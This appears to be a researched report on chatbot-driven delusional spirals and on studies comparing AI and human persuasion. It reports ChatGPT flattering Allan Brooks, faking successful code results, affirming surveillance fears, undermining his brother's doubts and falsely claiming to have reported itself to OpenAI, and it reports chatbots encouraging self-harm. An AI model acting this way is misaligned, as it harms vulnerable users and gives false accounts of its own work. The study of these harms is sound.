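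Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, ran simulated conversations, mostly with Claude Haiku 5.5. The model correctly criticized a delusional claim when shown it on its own, even though it had affirmed the same claim in conversation. It also disagreed explicitly when told partway through a conversation to be honest or asked to assess its own behavior. But within a few turns of the user returning to the subject, it went back to affirming the claim. Luthra suspects that the model's earlier agreement outweighed the correction, which would fit the self-consistency in real chat logs, but hasn't tested this.

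## Long conversations that ended in belief in a false discovery

Most of the conversations in these experiments lasted only a few minutes. In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter in Cobourg, Ontario, talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours over three weeks. He wrote about 90,000 words, and ChatGPT wrote more than a million. He came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the codes protecting the internet. Brooks later gave the transcript to *The New York Times*, whose investigation also appears in DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*.

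### From pi to broken codes

On May 6, Brooks watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, and that night he asked ChatGPT about the number. According to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), Brooks remarked that mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Within 36 messages, it told him he had "pierced the veil".

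Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, saw the first of these compliments as a turning point. Until then the replies had been fairly straightforward and accurate. The praise encouraged Brooks to propose more ideas, including that numbers might change over time. ChatGPT developed that idea into a theory, named it "chronoarithmics" and suggested uses for it.

Brooks had left high school without graduating, and he was skeptical. Eight hours after his first question, he asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT replied that he was "not even remotely crazy" and named people without formal degrees who had changed the world, such as Leonardo da Vinci. Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT kept reassuring him, though repeated answers from the same chatbot added little evidence. He also sent screenshots to friends, who were enthusiastic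 but couldn't check the mathematics either.

Brooks wanted proof, so ChatGPT began writing programs to test the theory, including on encryption. The first programs were real, but when they made little progress, ChatGPT reported successes that had not happened. Brooks had no training in computer science and couldn't tell that they were false. The mathematician Terence Tao, who looked at the material for the *Times*, said that models will often "just cheat" when asked to write code that verifies something, and that their long, structured replies look rigorous.

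These invented results probably did more damage than the praise. Someone who expects flattery can discount a compliment, but a report that a program has broken a code looks like an observation, and it would be strong evidence for the theory if it were true.

The supposed success also seemed urgent, because banks and governments depend on the same encryption. On May 15, Brooks warned the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and others, using messages that ChatGPT had prepared. Almost nobody answered, which should have made him less confident, but ChatGPT told him that people were silent because his findings were so serious. On May 17 it wrote that surveillance by a security agency was "now probable", and Brooks began looking through his curtains before going out.

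By then he was spending more than ten hours a day on ChatGPT, eating little and sleeping badly. He wrote that he needed human help and had lost his mind, and ChatGPT replied with more compliments. When his brother said he seemed manic, ChatGPT gave him reasons to think his brother was wrong.

The length of the conversation probably made this harder to stop. A language model bases each reply on the preceding text, and after a week that text overwhelmingly treated the theory as real. OpenAI had also recently given ChatGPT a memory of earlier chats, so starting a new chat didn't fully remove their influence.

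To test how much the conversation history mattered, the *Times* reporters gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts of fewer than 20 messages from the transcript and asked each model for the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, wherever in the conversation they started, so the problem was not limited to OpenAI's model. It also didn't depend on the sycophantic GPT-4o update described earlier, which OpenAI had withdrawn about a week before Brooks asked about pi.

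### How Brooks stopped believing it

Brooks consulted Gemini twice during the three weeks. The first time, it replied that if chronoarithmics worked, he would be a modern-day Einstein. On May 24 he opened a new Gemini chat and tried to ask more neutrally, because he realized his earlier questions had been leading. He described the discovery as a hypothetical and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)".

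Brooks then copied messages back and forth between the two chatbots for half an hour, until he was sure the theory was false and ChatGPT's replies acknowledged that it was. Gemini's replies had been encouraging when his question was leading and dismissive when it was neutral. In the reporters' test, Gemini was encouraging again once it had part of the transcript. These results suggest that the wording of the question and the conversation history mattered more than the model's knowledge of cryptography, although the reporters may not have used the same version of Gemini as Brooks.

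Shortly before Gemini answered, Brooks had also emailed dozens of junior researchers to say that he had decoded a message from aliens, and it bothered him that none had replied.

ChatGPT then apologized at length, produced documents about how it had misled Brooks and claimed to have reported itself to OpenAI's staff. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found that ChatGPT could not do this, and OpenAI confirmed it. ChatGPT was again inventing facts and agreeing with Brooks, who now believed it had deceived him, so its confession is poor evidence of what went wrong.

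Adler also applied OpenAI's safety tools to one of Brooks's conversations, which had more than 200 messages. According to Milton, ChatGPT agreed with Brooks unwaveringly in 86% of its messages and flattered him as unique in 91%.

### Jacob Irwin's faster-than-light theory

Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old in Wisconsin, had a similar experience that spring. Julie Jargon reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in July 2025 that Irwin had asked ChatGPT to find flaws in his theory of faster-than-light travel. ChatGPT encouraged him instead, and he became convinced he had made a breakthrough. When he showed signs of distress, it assured him he was fine. Irwin, who is on the autism spectrum but had no earlier diagnosis of a mental illness, needed hospital treatment that May for manic episodes.

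Irwin already had a theory when he turned to ChatGPT, whereas Brooks's grew out of the conversation. Both men asked for criticism, but that didn't protect either of them. Both theories were in fields where a person without training can't easily check an answer.

Irwin's mother later asked ChatGPT what had gone wrong, and it replied that it had failed to interrupt what could resemble a manic episode. News reports often quote this answer, but like ChatGPT's apology to Brooks, it was a response to someone who already thought the chatbot was at fault.

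Milton describes another man, Joe Alary, who spent five months and more than $25,000 on an AI companion and a grand unified theory of physics. He stopped believing in the work after programmers he had hired opened his files and found only meaningless fragments of code. Like Brooks, he finally changed his mind because of a source outside the conversation.

### Nineteen people's chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of such conversations. It covers 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people. Nine of the 19 had developed pseudoscientific theories, including one about faster-than-light travel. All of them came to treat the chatbot as sentient to some degree.

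The researchers found participants through a survey about whether chatbots can unintentionally cause harm, through journalists, and through the Human Line Project, a support group that Brooks helps run. They left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions. One of the 19 people died by suicide.

The team wrote definitions of 28 kinds of message and had a Gemini model label every message in the logs. These are some of the results:

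| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot summarizes what the user has said | 36.3% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot presents itself as sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot claims that others admire the user | 3.6% of chatbot messages |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |

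The paper puts the overall rate of sycophancy at more than 70% of chatbot messages in one passage and more than 80% in another. Both figures probably overstate the problem, because they count summaries of what the user said, which a good listener also gives. The 37.5% figure is more informative. For example, one chatbot told a user that an idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP".

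Chatbots also sometimes encouraged dangerous thoughts. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages, and the chatbot encouraged or assisted self-harm in response to 9.9% of them. Users expressed violent thoughts about others in 82 messages. The chatbot encouraged these thoughts in a third of cases, although the paper gives 17% elsewhere.

Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot presented itself as sentient. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to receive them.

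The model's labels contain many errors. They matched the majority label from human raters on 77.9% of a sample of 560 messages. Two researchers read all 133 messages that the model had labeled as violent thoughts and accepted the label for only 82.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* uses logs from 19 people recruited through the same support group and the media. Its statistical model estimates how long each delusional message keeps influencing later ones. A user's message strongly affected the chatbot, but this effect halved in less than one turn. The chatbot's effect on its own later messages took about two and a half turns to halve, so the effects of several messages could build up.

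In the fitted model, a typical chatbot endorses a delusion about 7% of the time when the conversation contains no earlier delusional messages. For roughly a quarter of chatbot messages, the chatbot's own earlier endorsements had multiplied the odds of another endorsement by at least 7.4, which would raise that 7% to about 36%. This fits the *Times* reporters' test, in which a short excerpt from Brooks's transcript was enough to get two other models to go along with the story.

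### What the logs leave open

Everyone in these studies had already come to harm, and the studies have no comparison group of people who had equally long conversations without becoming delusional. Suppose 10,000 people each spend weeks discussing a theory with a chatbot, which flatters 8,000 of them. Ten people come to believe in a false discovery, eight from the flattered group and two from the other. That is one in 1,000 people in each group, so flattery made no difference. But anyone who read only those ten people's logs would find flattery in eight and might conclude that it caused the false beliefs.

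A better study would compare these logs with equally long chatbot conversations in which people developed their own theories but kept their doubts. If the chatbot called the ideas historic just as often in both groups, its flattery would do little to explain why only one group became convinced.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* used the order of messages to infer that users and chatbots influenced each other. This is some evidence about cause, but a third factor could produce the same pattern. For instance, someone who is sleeping less and less might write in ways that draw stranger replies, and might also become more delusional because of the lost sleep rather than the replies.

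Some psychiatrists have suggested that the delusions might have developed much the same way whatever the chatbot wrote. Radio and television have shaped the content of people's delusions without necessarily causing them. The researchers couldn't ethically settle this by running an experiment to make people delusional. Moore concluded that chatbots seem to "encourage, or at least play a role in" delusional spirals (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*).

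The people involved also differed in how vulnerable they were beforehand. Brooks had no history of mental illness. Tom Millar, another member of the support group, had post-traumatic stress disorder before ChatGPT praised his theory of the Big Bang. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports a lawsuit by a man with bipolar disorder who says ChatGPT worsened his existing delusions. The same flattery might start a false belief in one person and worsen an existing illness in another. Moore and colleagues had no official diagnoses for their participants, so they couldn't tell these cases apart.

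### How common these cases are

The Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases by the time Chandra and colleagues wrote their paper in early 2026. That count includes only people who found the group or whose families did. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' case notes that identified 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Clinicians don't always ask about chatbots, so their notes probably miss some cases.

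The companies can search far more conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 of its roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. The estimate doesn't show how many of them became ill or got worse because of ChatGPT, since some people have psychosis or mania whether or not they use a chatbot. It could also miss people who calmly discuss a false theory.

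In early 2026, researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto published *Who's in Charge?*, an analysis of about 1.5 million Claude conversations. They found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in roughly one in 1,300 conversations. This is a more direct measure of what a chatbot does, but it counts risky conversations, not people who ended up with false beliefs.

OpenAI's figure is almost 2,000 times the Human Line Project's, and neither measures how many people a chatbot has convinced of a false discovery. Such cases are probably a very small share of all chatbot use.

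### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

Journalists often call these episodes "AI psychosis". James MacCabe, who studies psychosis at King's College London, objected to the term in a 2025 *Wired* article by Robert Hart because the reported cases involve almost only delusions. Psychosis can also include hallucinations, disorganized thought and speech, and difficulty functioning. Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions", which names a symptom rather than a diagnosis.

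Even the word "delusion" may not fit every case. The standard American diagnostic manual defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence." Brooks repeatedly looked for conflicting evidence, and he gave up his belief the day he got evidence he could follow.

Professionals also disagreed about Brooks's mental state. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features", including lack of sleep and grandiose ideas. She also thought his cannabis use was significant, since cannabis can cause psychosis. Brooks replied that he had smoked for decades without psychological problems. A therapist he began seeing in July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Vasan judged from the transcript, while the therapist met Brooks after he had stopped believing in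 the discovery, which may explain part of the disagreement.

One clinical explanation is the stress-vulnerability model, in which people differ in their susceptibility to psychosis and stress can push some of them into illness. A chatbot could add to the stress by telling someone that governments are watching and keeping them awake to deal with it. Testing odd ideas against other people's reactions normally offers some protection, but a chatbot that always approves can replace some of those reactions. On this account, the term "AI psychosis" is misleading partly because it suggests that AI is the whole cause.

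The philosopher Lucy Osler, who places less weight on diagnosis, argues in *Hallucinating with AI* that people don't think only inside their heads. Someone with a poor memory may rely on a notebook so heavily that it becomes part of how they remember, and if the notebook is wrong, they remember wrongly. Chatbots can introduce errors in the same way, and they can also affirm and build on a user's own false belief. Osler calls this hallucinating with AI, as opposed to an AI hallucinating at the user.

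Unlike a notebook, a chatbot also seems like another person who shares the belief, which can make the belief feel more real. Brooks's case fits this account well because neither he nor ChatGPT produced the theory alone. He contributed the idea that numbers change over time, and ChatGPT added the name, the code and the fake results. However, Osler's argument uses "hallucinating" to cover false beliefs and memories, while clinicians use the word for perceiving things that aren't there. The argument also describes how such a belief forms but doesn't predict who will develop one.

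### Lawsuits and company responses

Brooks sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2025. He claims that ChatGPT's design was defective and negligent and that the company failed to warn users, according to *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, a page by Tech Justice Law, the group representing him. Besides damages, he wants OpenAI to make ChatGPT less likely to create psychological dependency, to alert a user's emergency contacts to signs of delusion, and to accept an independent monitor. He also wants warning labels. The labels that Ibrahim and colleagues tested had no clear effect on a sycophantic chatbot's influence.

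In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists Brooks's and Irwin's cases. By December 1, 2026, the group had grown to 33 cases (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). Many of them concern suicide rather than false discoveries. Eight US states filed separate suits against OpenAI on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares the states' suits to earlier claims against Meta.

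OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. If the court agrees, the plaintiffs can't use strict product liability, which lets them win by showing that a product was defective even if its maker was careful. They could still argue that OpenAI was negligent. Either way, Brooks would have to show that ChatGPT caused his harm. The court can consider his full transcript and medical history, which is more than the researchers had for most of their participants.

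OpenAI called Brooks's experience "an incredibly heartbreaking situation". In August 2025 it announced reminders to take breaks during long sessions and released GPT-5, which it had designed to be less sycophantic. It later said that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced inappropriate responses to users in distress by 65% to 80%. Anthropic said it was working on having Claude treat users' theories critically and express concern about grandiose thoughts. Google pointed to a page warning that Gemini sometimes puts plausible text ahead of accuracy.

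Moore and colleagues still found sycophancy and delusions in chats with GPT-5, which made up 11.8% of the chats they studied. They had too little data to tell whether GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o.

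## Persuasion by machines compared with persuasion by people

Allan Brooks kept believing ChatGPT despite his brother's doubts, but one case can't show whether chatbots are generally more persuasive than people. Researchers have tested this by having models and people argue for the same positions, and the results have changed considerably since 2023.

### Early findings of rough parity

Huang and Wang (2023), in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, pooled 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. Overall, AI communicators influenced people about as much as human ones, though they had less effect on what people intended to do. The AI communicators included virtual assistants, robot journalists and AI doctors, and most of the experiments probably predate ChatGPT.

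*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) covers only language models. Its search, which ended in May 2025, found seven studies with 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons between models and people. On average, the models were more persuasive than people by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. But the results varied between studies far more than chance would explain. Five of the 12 comparisons used versions of GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and in seven, people read a single message instead of holding a conversation.

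Conversation seems to suit models better than single messages do. After adjusting for the model and the subject, Hölbling and colleagues found that models did about half a standard deviation better against people in conversations than in single messages. That estimate is fragile because it comes from only 12 comparisons, but conversation also helped in a much larger set of experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had models argue for political positions with 76,977 people in the UK. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%.

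*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), one of the seven studies in the meta-analysis, raised a different possibility, that models might persuade by using what they know about a person. In the study, 900 people held ten-minute debates with either another participant or GPT-4 on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

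When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that people would end up closer to its side were 81% higher than when their opponent was a human without the details. This means that when one was more persuasive than the other, it was GPT-4 about 64% of the time (odds of 1.81 to 1). Without the details, GPT-4's odds were 22% higher than the human's, which could be due to chance.

The original paper concluded that the personal details made GPT-4 more persuasive. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) then corrected a calculation error in *Author Correction*, and the direct comparison between GPT-4 with and without the details is no longer statistically significant (P = 0.07, originally reported as 0.04). The effect of personal details is probably small. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, three ways of tailoring arguments to the individual added an average of 0.43 points on a 100-point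 scale, and none added more than one point.

Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debates, and its human opponents wrote more than it did. The researchers were therefore keeping GPT-4 unusually brief when it nearly tied with people in the debates where GPT-4 had no personal details about its opponents.

### Models against trained persuaders

Most of these studies compared models with ordinary people who had little reason to try hard. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited the best human persuaders they could find and paid them to win. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

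In the first three experiments, each person rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or a model. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all instructed to persuade by giving information.

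| Human persuaders | Number | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The models shifted people by about 13 points, more than any of the human groups did. The tournament winners had survived four elimination rounds that began with 1,154 people. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions themselves and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations and earned £140 an hour. The most persuasive person in each of these three groups won £1,000.

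The researchers found no sign that any individual person was as persuasive as the models. The highest individual estimate, for a debater, was 9.9 points, while the models averaged 13.9 in the two experiments used for this comparison. Individual estimates are noisy because people averaged only about 8 to 25 conversations each, depending on the group, so the researchers moved extreme estimates towards the group's average. Without this adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than the models' average, but about 16 would be expected to be by chance if everyone were exactly as persuasive as the models.

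The models were also better at winning over opponents. Among people who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

### Donations, and what remained months later

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations, because people can change an opinion rating on a slider without giving anything up. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked to one of the canvassers or to Claude Opus 4.6, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence.

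Claude persuaded more people to donate than the canvassers did, and got larger donations from those who gave. People also rated it as more empathetic, which suggests that a model doesn't persuade by facts alone. But these ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced, since Claude scored higher on all 14 questions about how the persuader had encouraged people to donate. The stakes were also low, because people were giving away a pound that the researchers had just given them.

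In September 2026 the researchers asked everyone again. In the policy experiments, 2,782 people re-rated their views 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among them, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which reduced the models' lead to 1.5 points. Only the models' remaining effect was statistically significant. In the donation experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

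Most of a single conversation's effect on political opinions wears off within months. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. By contrast, the conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories kept their effect for at least two months. Daily conversations with the same chatbot leave the effect little time to fade, but these experiments didn't test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

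### Slowing the model down

A debater in the first experiment typically took 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models wrote 294 words in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that this difference explained the models' lead, and tested the idea in two ways.

The researchers first tried to improve the debaters. Forty-three debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practice against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person's opinion, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. After coaching, their messages were 19% longer and their conversations contained 54% more fact-checkable claims. The debaters became about one point more persuasive, which could be due to chance, and the models still beat them by 4.1 points.

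The researchers also limited some of the models to human speed and length. These models waited about 92 seconds before each reply and wrote an average of 55 words. Their lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of less than two points either way. They were 4.2 points less persuasive than models without these limits.

The limits mainly reduced how informative people found the conversation. Ratings of argument strength and of how much people had learned each fell by nearly 12 points out of 100. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by about half as much. People also found the slower models more human.

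Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the most important factor is claim density, the number of fact-checkable statements a persuader makes in one conversation. The unrestricted models averaged about 37 and the restricted ones about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density accounted for 89% of the differences in how persuasive they were. Once the researchers adjusted for it, unrestricted models were no longer significantly more persuasive than people.

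Making more claims might be more persuasive for three reasons. Each claim might add a little to the case. People might also treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. Or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular person. If each claim has a 3% chance of being that argument, 12 claims have a 31% chance of including it, and 37 claims have a 68% chance. A model can try all the arguments, while a person typing short messages has to guess which one will work.

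But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The coached debaters' increase of 54% came to only 1.6 claims, implying they went from about three claims per conversation to between four and five. The slowed-down models made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but only tied with them in persuasiveness. People may persuade more with each claim, perhaps because they choose their claims better. When the researchers included the slowed-down models in their calculation, people were 1.4 points more persuasive than their number of claims would predict, though this narrowly missed statistical significance.

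The test also changed several things at once. People have time to think of objections when a model takes a minute and a half to reply, but not when it instantly sends 300 words. The experiment therefore shows that speed and length together produce the model's lead, but not how much of that lead comes from its claims.

The 2025 experiments come closer to testing the effect of claims directly, because the researchers randomly assigned the models' instructions. Models told to rely on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Models told to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values were less persuasive than those told to use facts. Each additional claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points. Across all conditions, claim density explained 44% of the differences in persuasiveness, compared with 89%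 in the later work.

Chatbots may also be making more claims per message. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reused one of the 2025 instructions and 60 of the political positions with a newer model. That model made 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the earlier experiments. The increase is most likely due to the newer model, although the study didn't compare the two models side by side.

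### True and false claims

If persuasion depends on the number of claims, a persuader gains by making more of them, whether or not they are true. The 2025 experiments found that the most persuasive settings tended to be the least accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI system to check 466,769 claims, and professional fact-checkers' ratings of a sample largely agreed with it. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the share fell when the researchers told the most persuasive models to concentrate on information:

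| Model | Accurate claims when told to use information | Accurate claims with other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

Training had a similar effect. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The researchers also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would make about 22 claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate.

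False claims don't seem to make these models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A simpler explanation for the inaccurate claims is that a model told to produce many facts runs out of good ones and starts to make mistakes. That would be a particular danger with a new theory, which has few established facts to support it.

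Listeners barely penalize inaccurate claims. In the 2026 experiments, inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and did as much to make people feel they had learned a lot. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). The findings on fluent explanations were similar, but those participants were judging an answer to somebody else's question, while the people in these experiments were in a conversation and could have asked for a source.

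People may become more cautious if they know what the persuader wants. According to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent makes it less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not change how persuasive they were.

### A quiz with right and wrong answers

Policy opinions can't be scored as right or wrong, so the experiments above can't show how much a persuader harms people's accuracy. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2026) used a quiz instead. The paper revises a 2025 preprint whose lead author was Philipp Schoenegger.

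The first experiment had 1,242 participants, of whom 888 took a ten-question quiz. Each question had two possible answers, and quiz takers earned money for choosing the right one. Some worked alone, while the rest chatted about each question with a persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that its input "may or may not be helpful".

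Quiz takers chose the answer that Claude promoted 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Claude's lead was 3.5 percentage points when it argued for the right answer and 10.3 when it argued for the wrong one. The effects on accuracy were as follows:

| Persuader | Accuracy when arguing for the right answer | Accuracy when arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
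| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who worked alone got 70.2% right. Deception by Claude therefore lowered quiz takers' accuracy by 15.1 percentage points, about twice the 7.8-point drop from deception by people. Honest help from Claude also raised accuracy more than honest help from people did. The gains and losses nearly cancelled, so quiz takers averaged about 69% with Claude and 70% with a human persuader across both kinds of question. On balance, having a partner that could answer most of the questions left them no better off than working alone.

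Claude's larger lead over human persuaders in deception doesn't necessarily mean it has a special talent for lying. Quiz takers already knew most of the answers, which left less room to raise their scores than to lower them. When human persuaders argued for the right answer, quiz takers chose it 85% of the time, so Claude couldn't do much better.

A second experiment with another model, DeepSeek v3, gave weaker results. Quiz takers followed DeepSeek 62.6% of the time and human persuaders 59.3% of the time on the same types of question, a difference that could be due to chance. DeepSeek was significantly more persuasive than people only when it argued for the wrong answer (34.7% versus 28.2%). This comparison is less reliable than the one with Claude, because the human results came from the first experiment and the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two experiments.

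### Learning to distrust a persuader

Claude's advantage over human persuaders shrank as the quiz went on. On the first question, quiz takers followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed human persuaders. Claude then lost about one point with each question, which would leave a lead of about four points by the tenth. DeepSeek lost about 0.8 points per question. Human persuaders were as influential at the end as at the beginning.

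The models lost influence mainly when they argued for wrong answers, which suggests that people were learning to distrust them. Liu and colleagues found that after Claude argued for a wrong answer and quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident in the right one, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. With human persuaders, a similar experience made almost no difference (59.1% versus 60.0%). People may have forgiven a person for a mistake but taken the model's confident error as a sign of how it worked. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and the people who recognized Claude's errors may already have known more.

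People need to know the right answer to notice that a persuader is wrong. Some of the quiz's wrong answers were obvious, such as Lassie Armstrong for the first person on the moon. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used harder questions about physics, logic and probability, on which people did no better than guessing. In one of its experiments, participants discussed four questions with a model that was either always right or always wrong. The model then tried to talk them out of a correct answer they were, on average, 95% confident in.

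When the researchers revealed the right answer after each question, people quickly learned whether to trust a model. One that had always been right talked 67% of them out of their correct answer, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. When the researchers didn't reveal the answers, the figures were 38% for the model that had always been right and 48% for the one that had always been wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the answers, four conversations with a model that was wrong every time did not measurably teach people to distrust it. Someone with a new theory of physics is in the same position, because nobody reveals the right answer.

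Jones and colleagues also compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants. People ended up with the answer their adviser promoted 83% of the time with GPT-5 and 65% of the time with a person. Everyone in this experiment saw the right answers afterwards. A record of being right helped GPT-5 a great deal but hardly helped human advisers. On the last question, GPT-5 succeeded 90% of the time with such a record and 55% with a mixed one, compared with 51% and 45% for people. An AI that earns trust on questions with clear answers may therefore become more persuasive on questions without them.

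### Many claims or strong conviction

The two main groups of researchers disagree about what makes models persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues point to the number of claims models make, while Liu and colleagues suggest that models express more conviction than people do. The quiz chats show how easily many claims and strong conviction occur together. On the question of which painting made Edvard Munch famous, one human persuader wrote only that they knew the artist well and that he had painted *The Scream*. Claude wrote that it was "definitely" *The Scream*, described the face and the orange sky, dismissed the other painting as invented and gave the picture's sale price.

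To measure conviction, Liu and colleagues counted three kinds of words. Maximizers, such as "completely" and "totally", express the highest possible degree, and boosters, such as "deeply", express a high one. Hedges, such as "maybe", express doubt. The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step:

indirect effect = a × b

Here a is how much more often Claude used a kind of word than people did, and b is how strongly that kind of word predicted that quiz takers would agree. For maximizers, a was 0.15 and b was 10.4, so maximizers accounted for about 1.5 percentage points of Claude's lead.

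When the researchers considered conviction, emotional tone and length together, only maximizers had a statistically significant indirect effect. In this calculation, maximizers accounted for about 1.4 points of Claude's 7.9-point lead. The number of words accounted for 4.8 points, but the margin of error ran from −1.4 to 10.9, so the true figure could be zero or more than the entire lead. Length may therefore have mattered more than conviction in the quiz. DeepSeek used maximizers more often than Claude did but was less persuasive.

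Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the models in their conversations were more persuasive because they expressed more conviction. The models used fewer maximizers, boosters and hedges than the human persuaders. Adjusting for all three didn't reduce the models' lead, so strong wording can't explain why those models were more persuasive.

Conviction could still matter in ways that word counts miss. The sentence "It sold for 120 million" contains no maximizer, such as "absolutely", but sounds completely sure. A persuader who makes 37 flat statements of fact in a quarter of an hour probably seems more certain than one who makes three, so the number of claims may itself measure conviction. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, for instance, readers trusted an answer much less when it began with "I am not sure".

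Each group's instructions to its models also favored the cause that the group found. Hackenburg and colleagues told their models to supply information and let them write at length about policies, which offer many statistics to cite. Liu and colleagues told theirs to be very concise and casual, on questions that a single fact could settle. A persuader with room for only one fact can't add more, so how firmly it states that fact may matter more. Researchers could separate the effects of the number of claims and the confidence by giving people messages with either three or twelve claims, in tentative and confident versions, while keeping the length and waiting time the same.

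### Limits of the comparison

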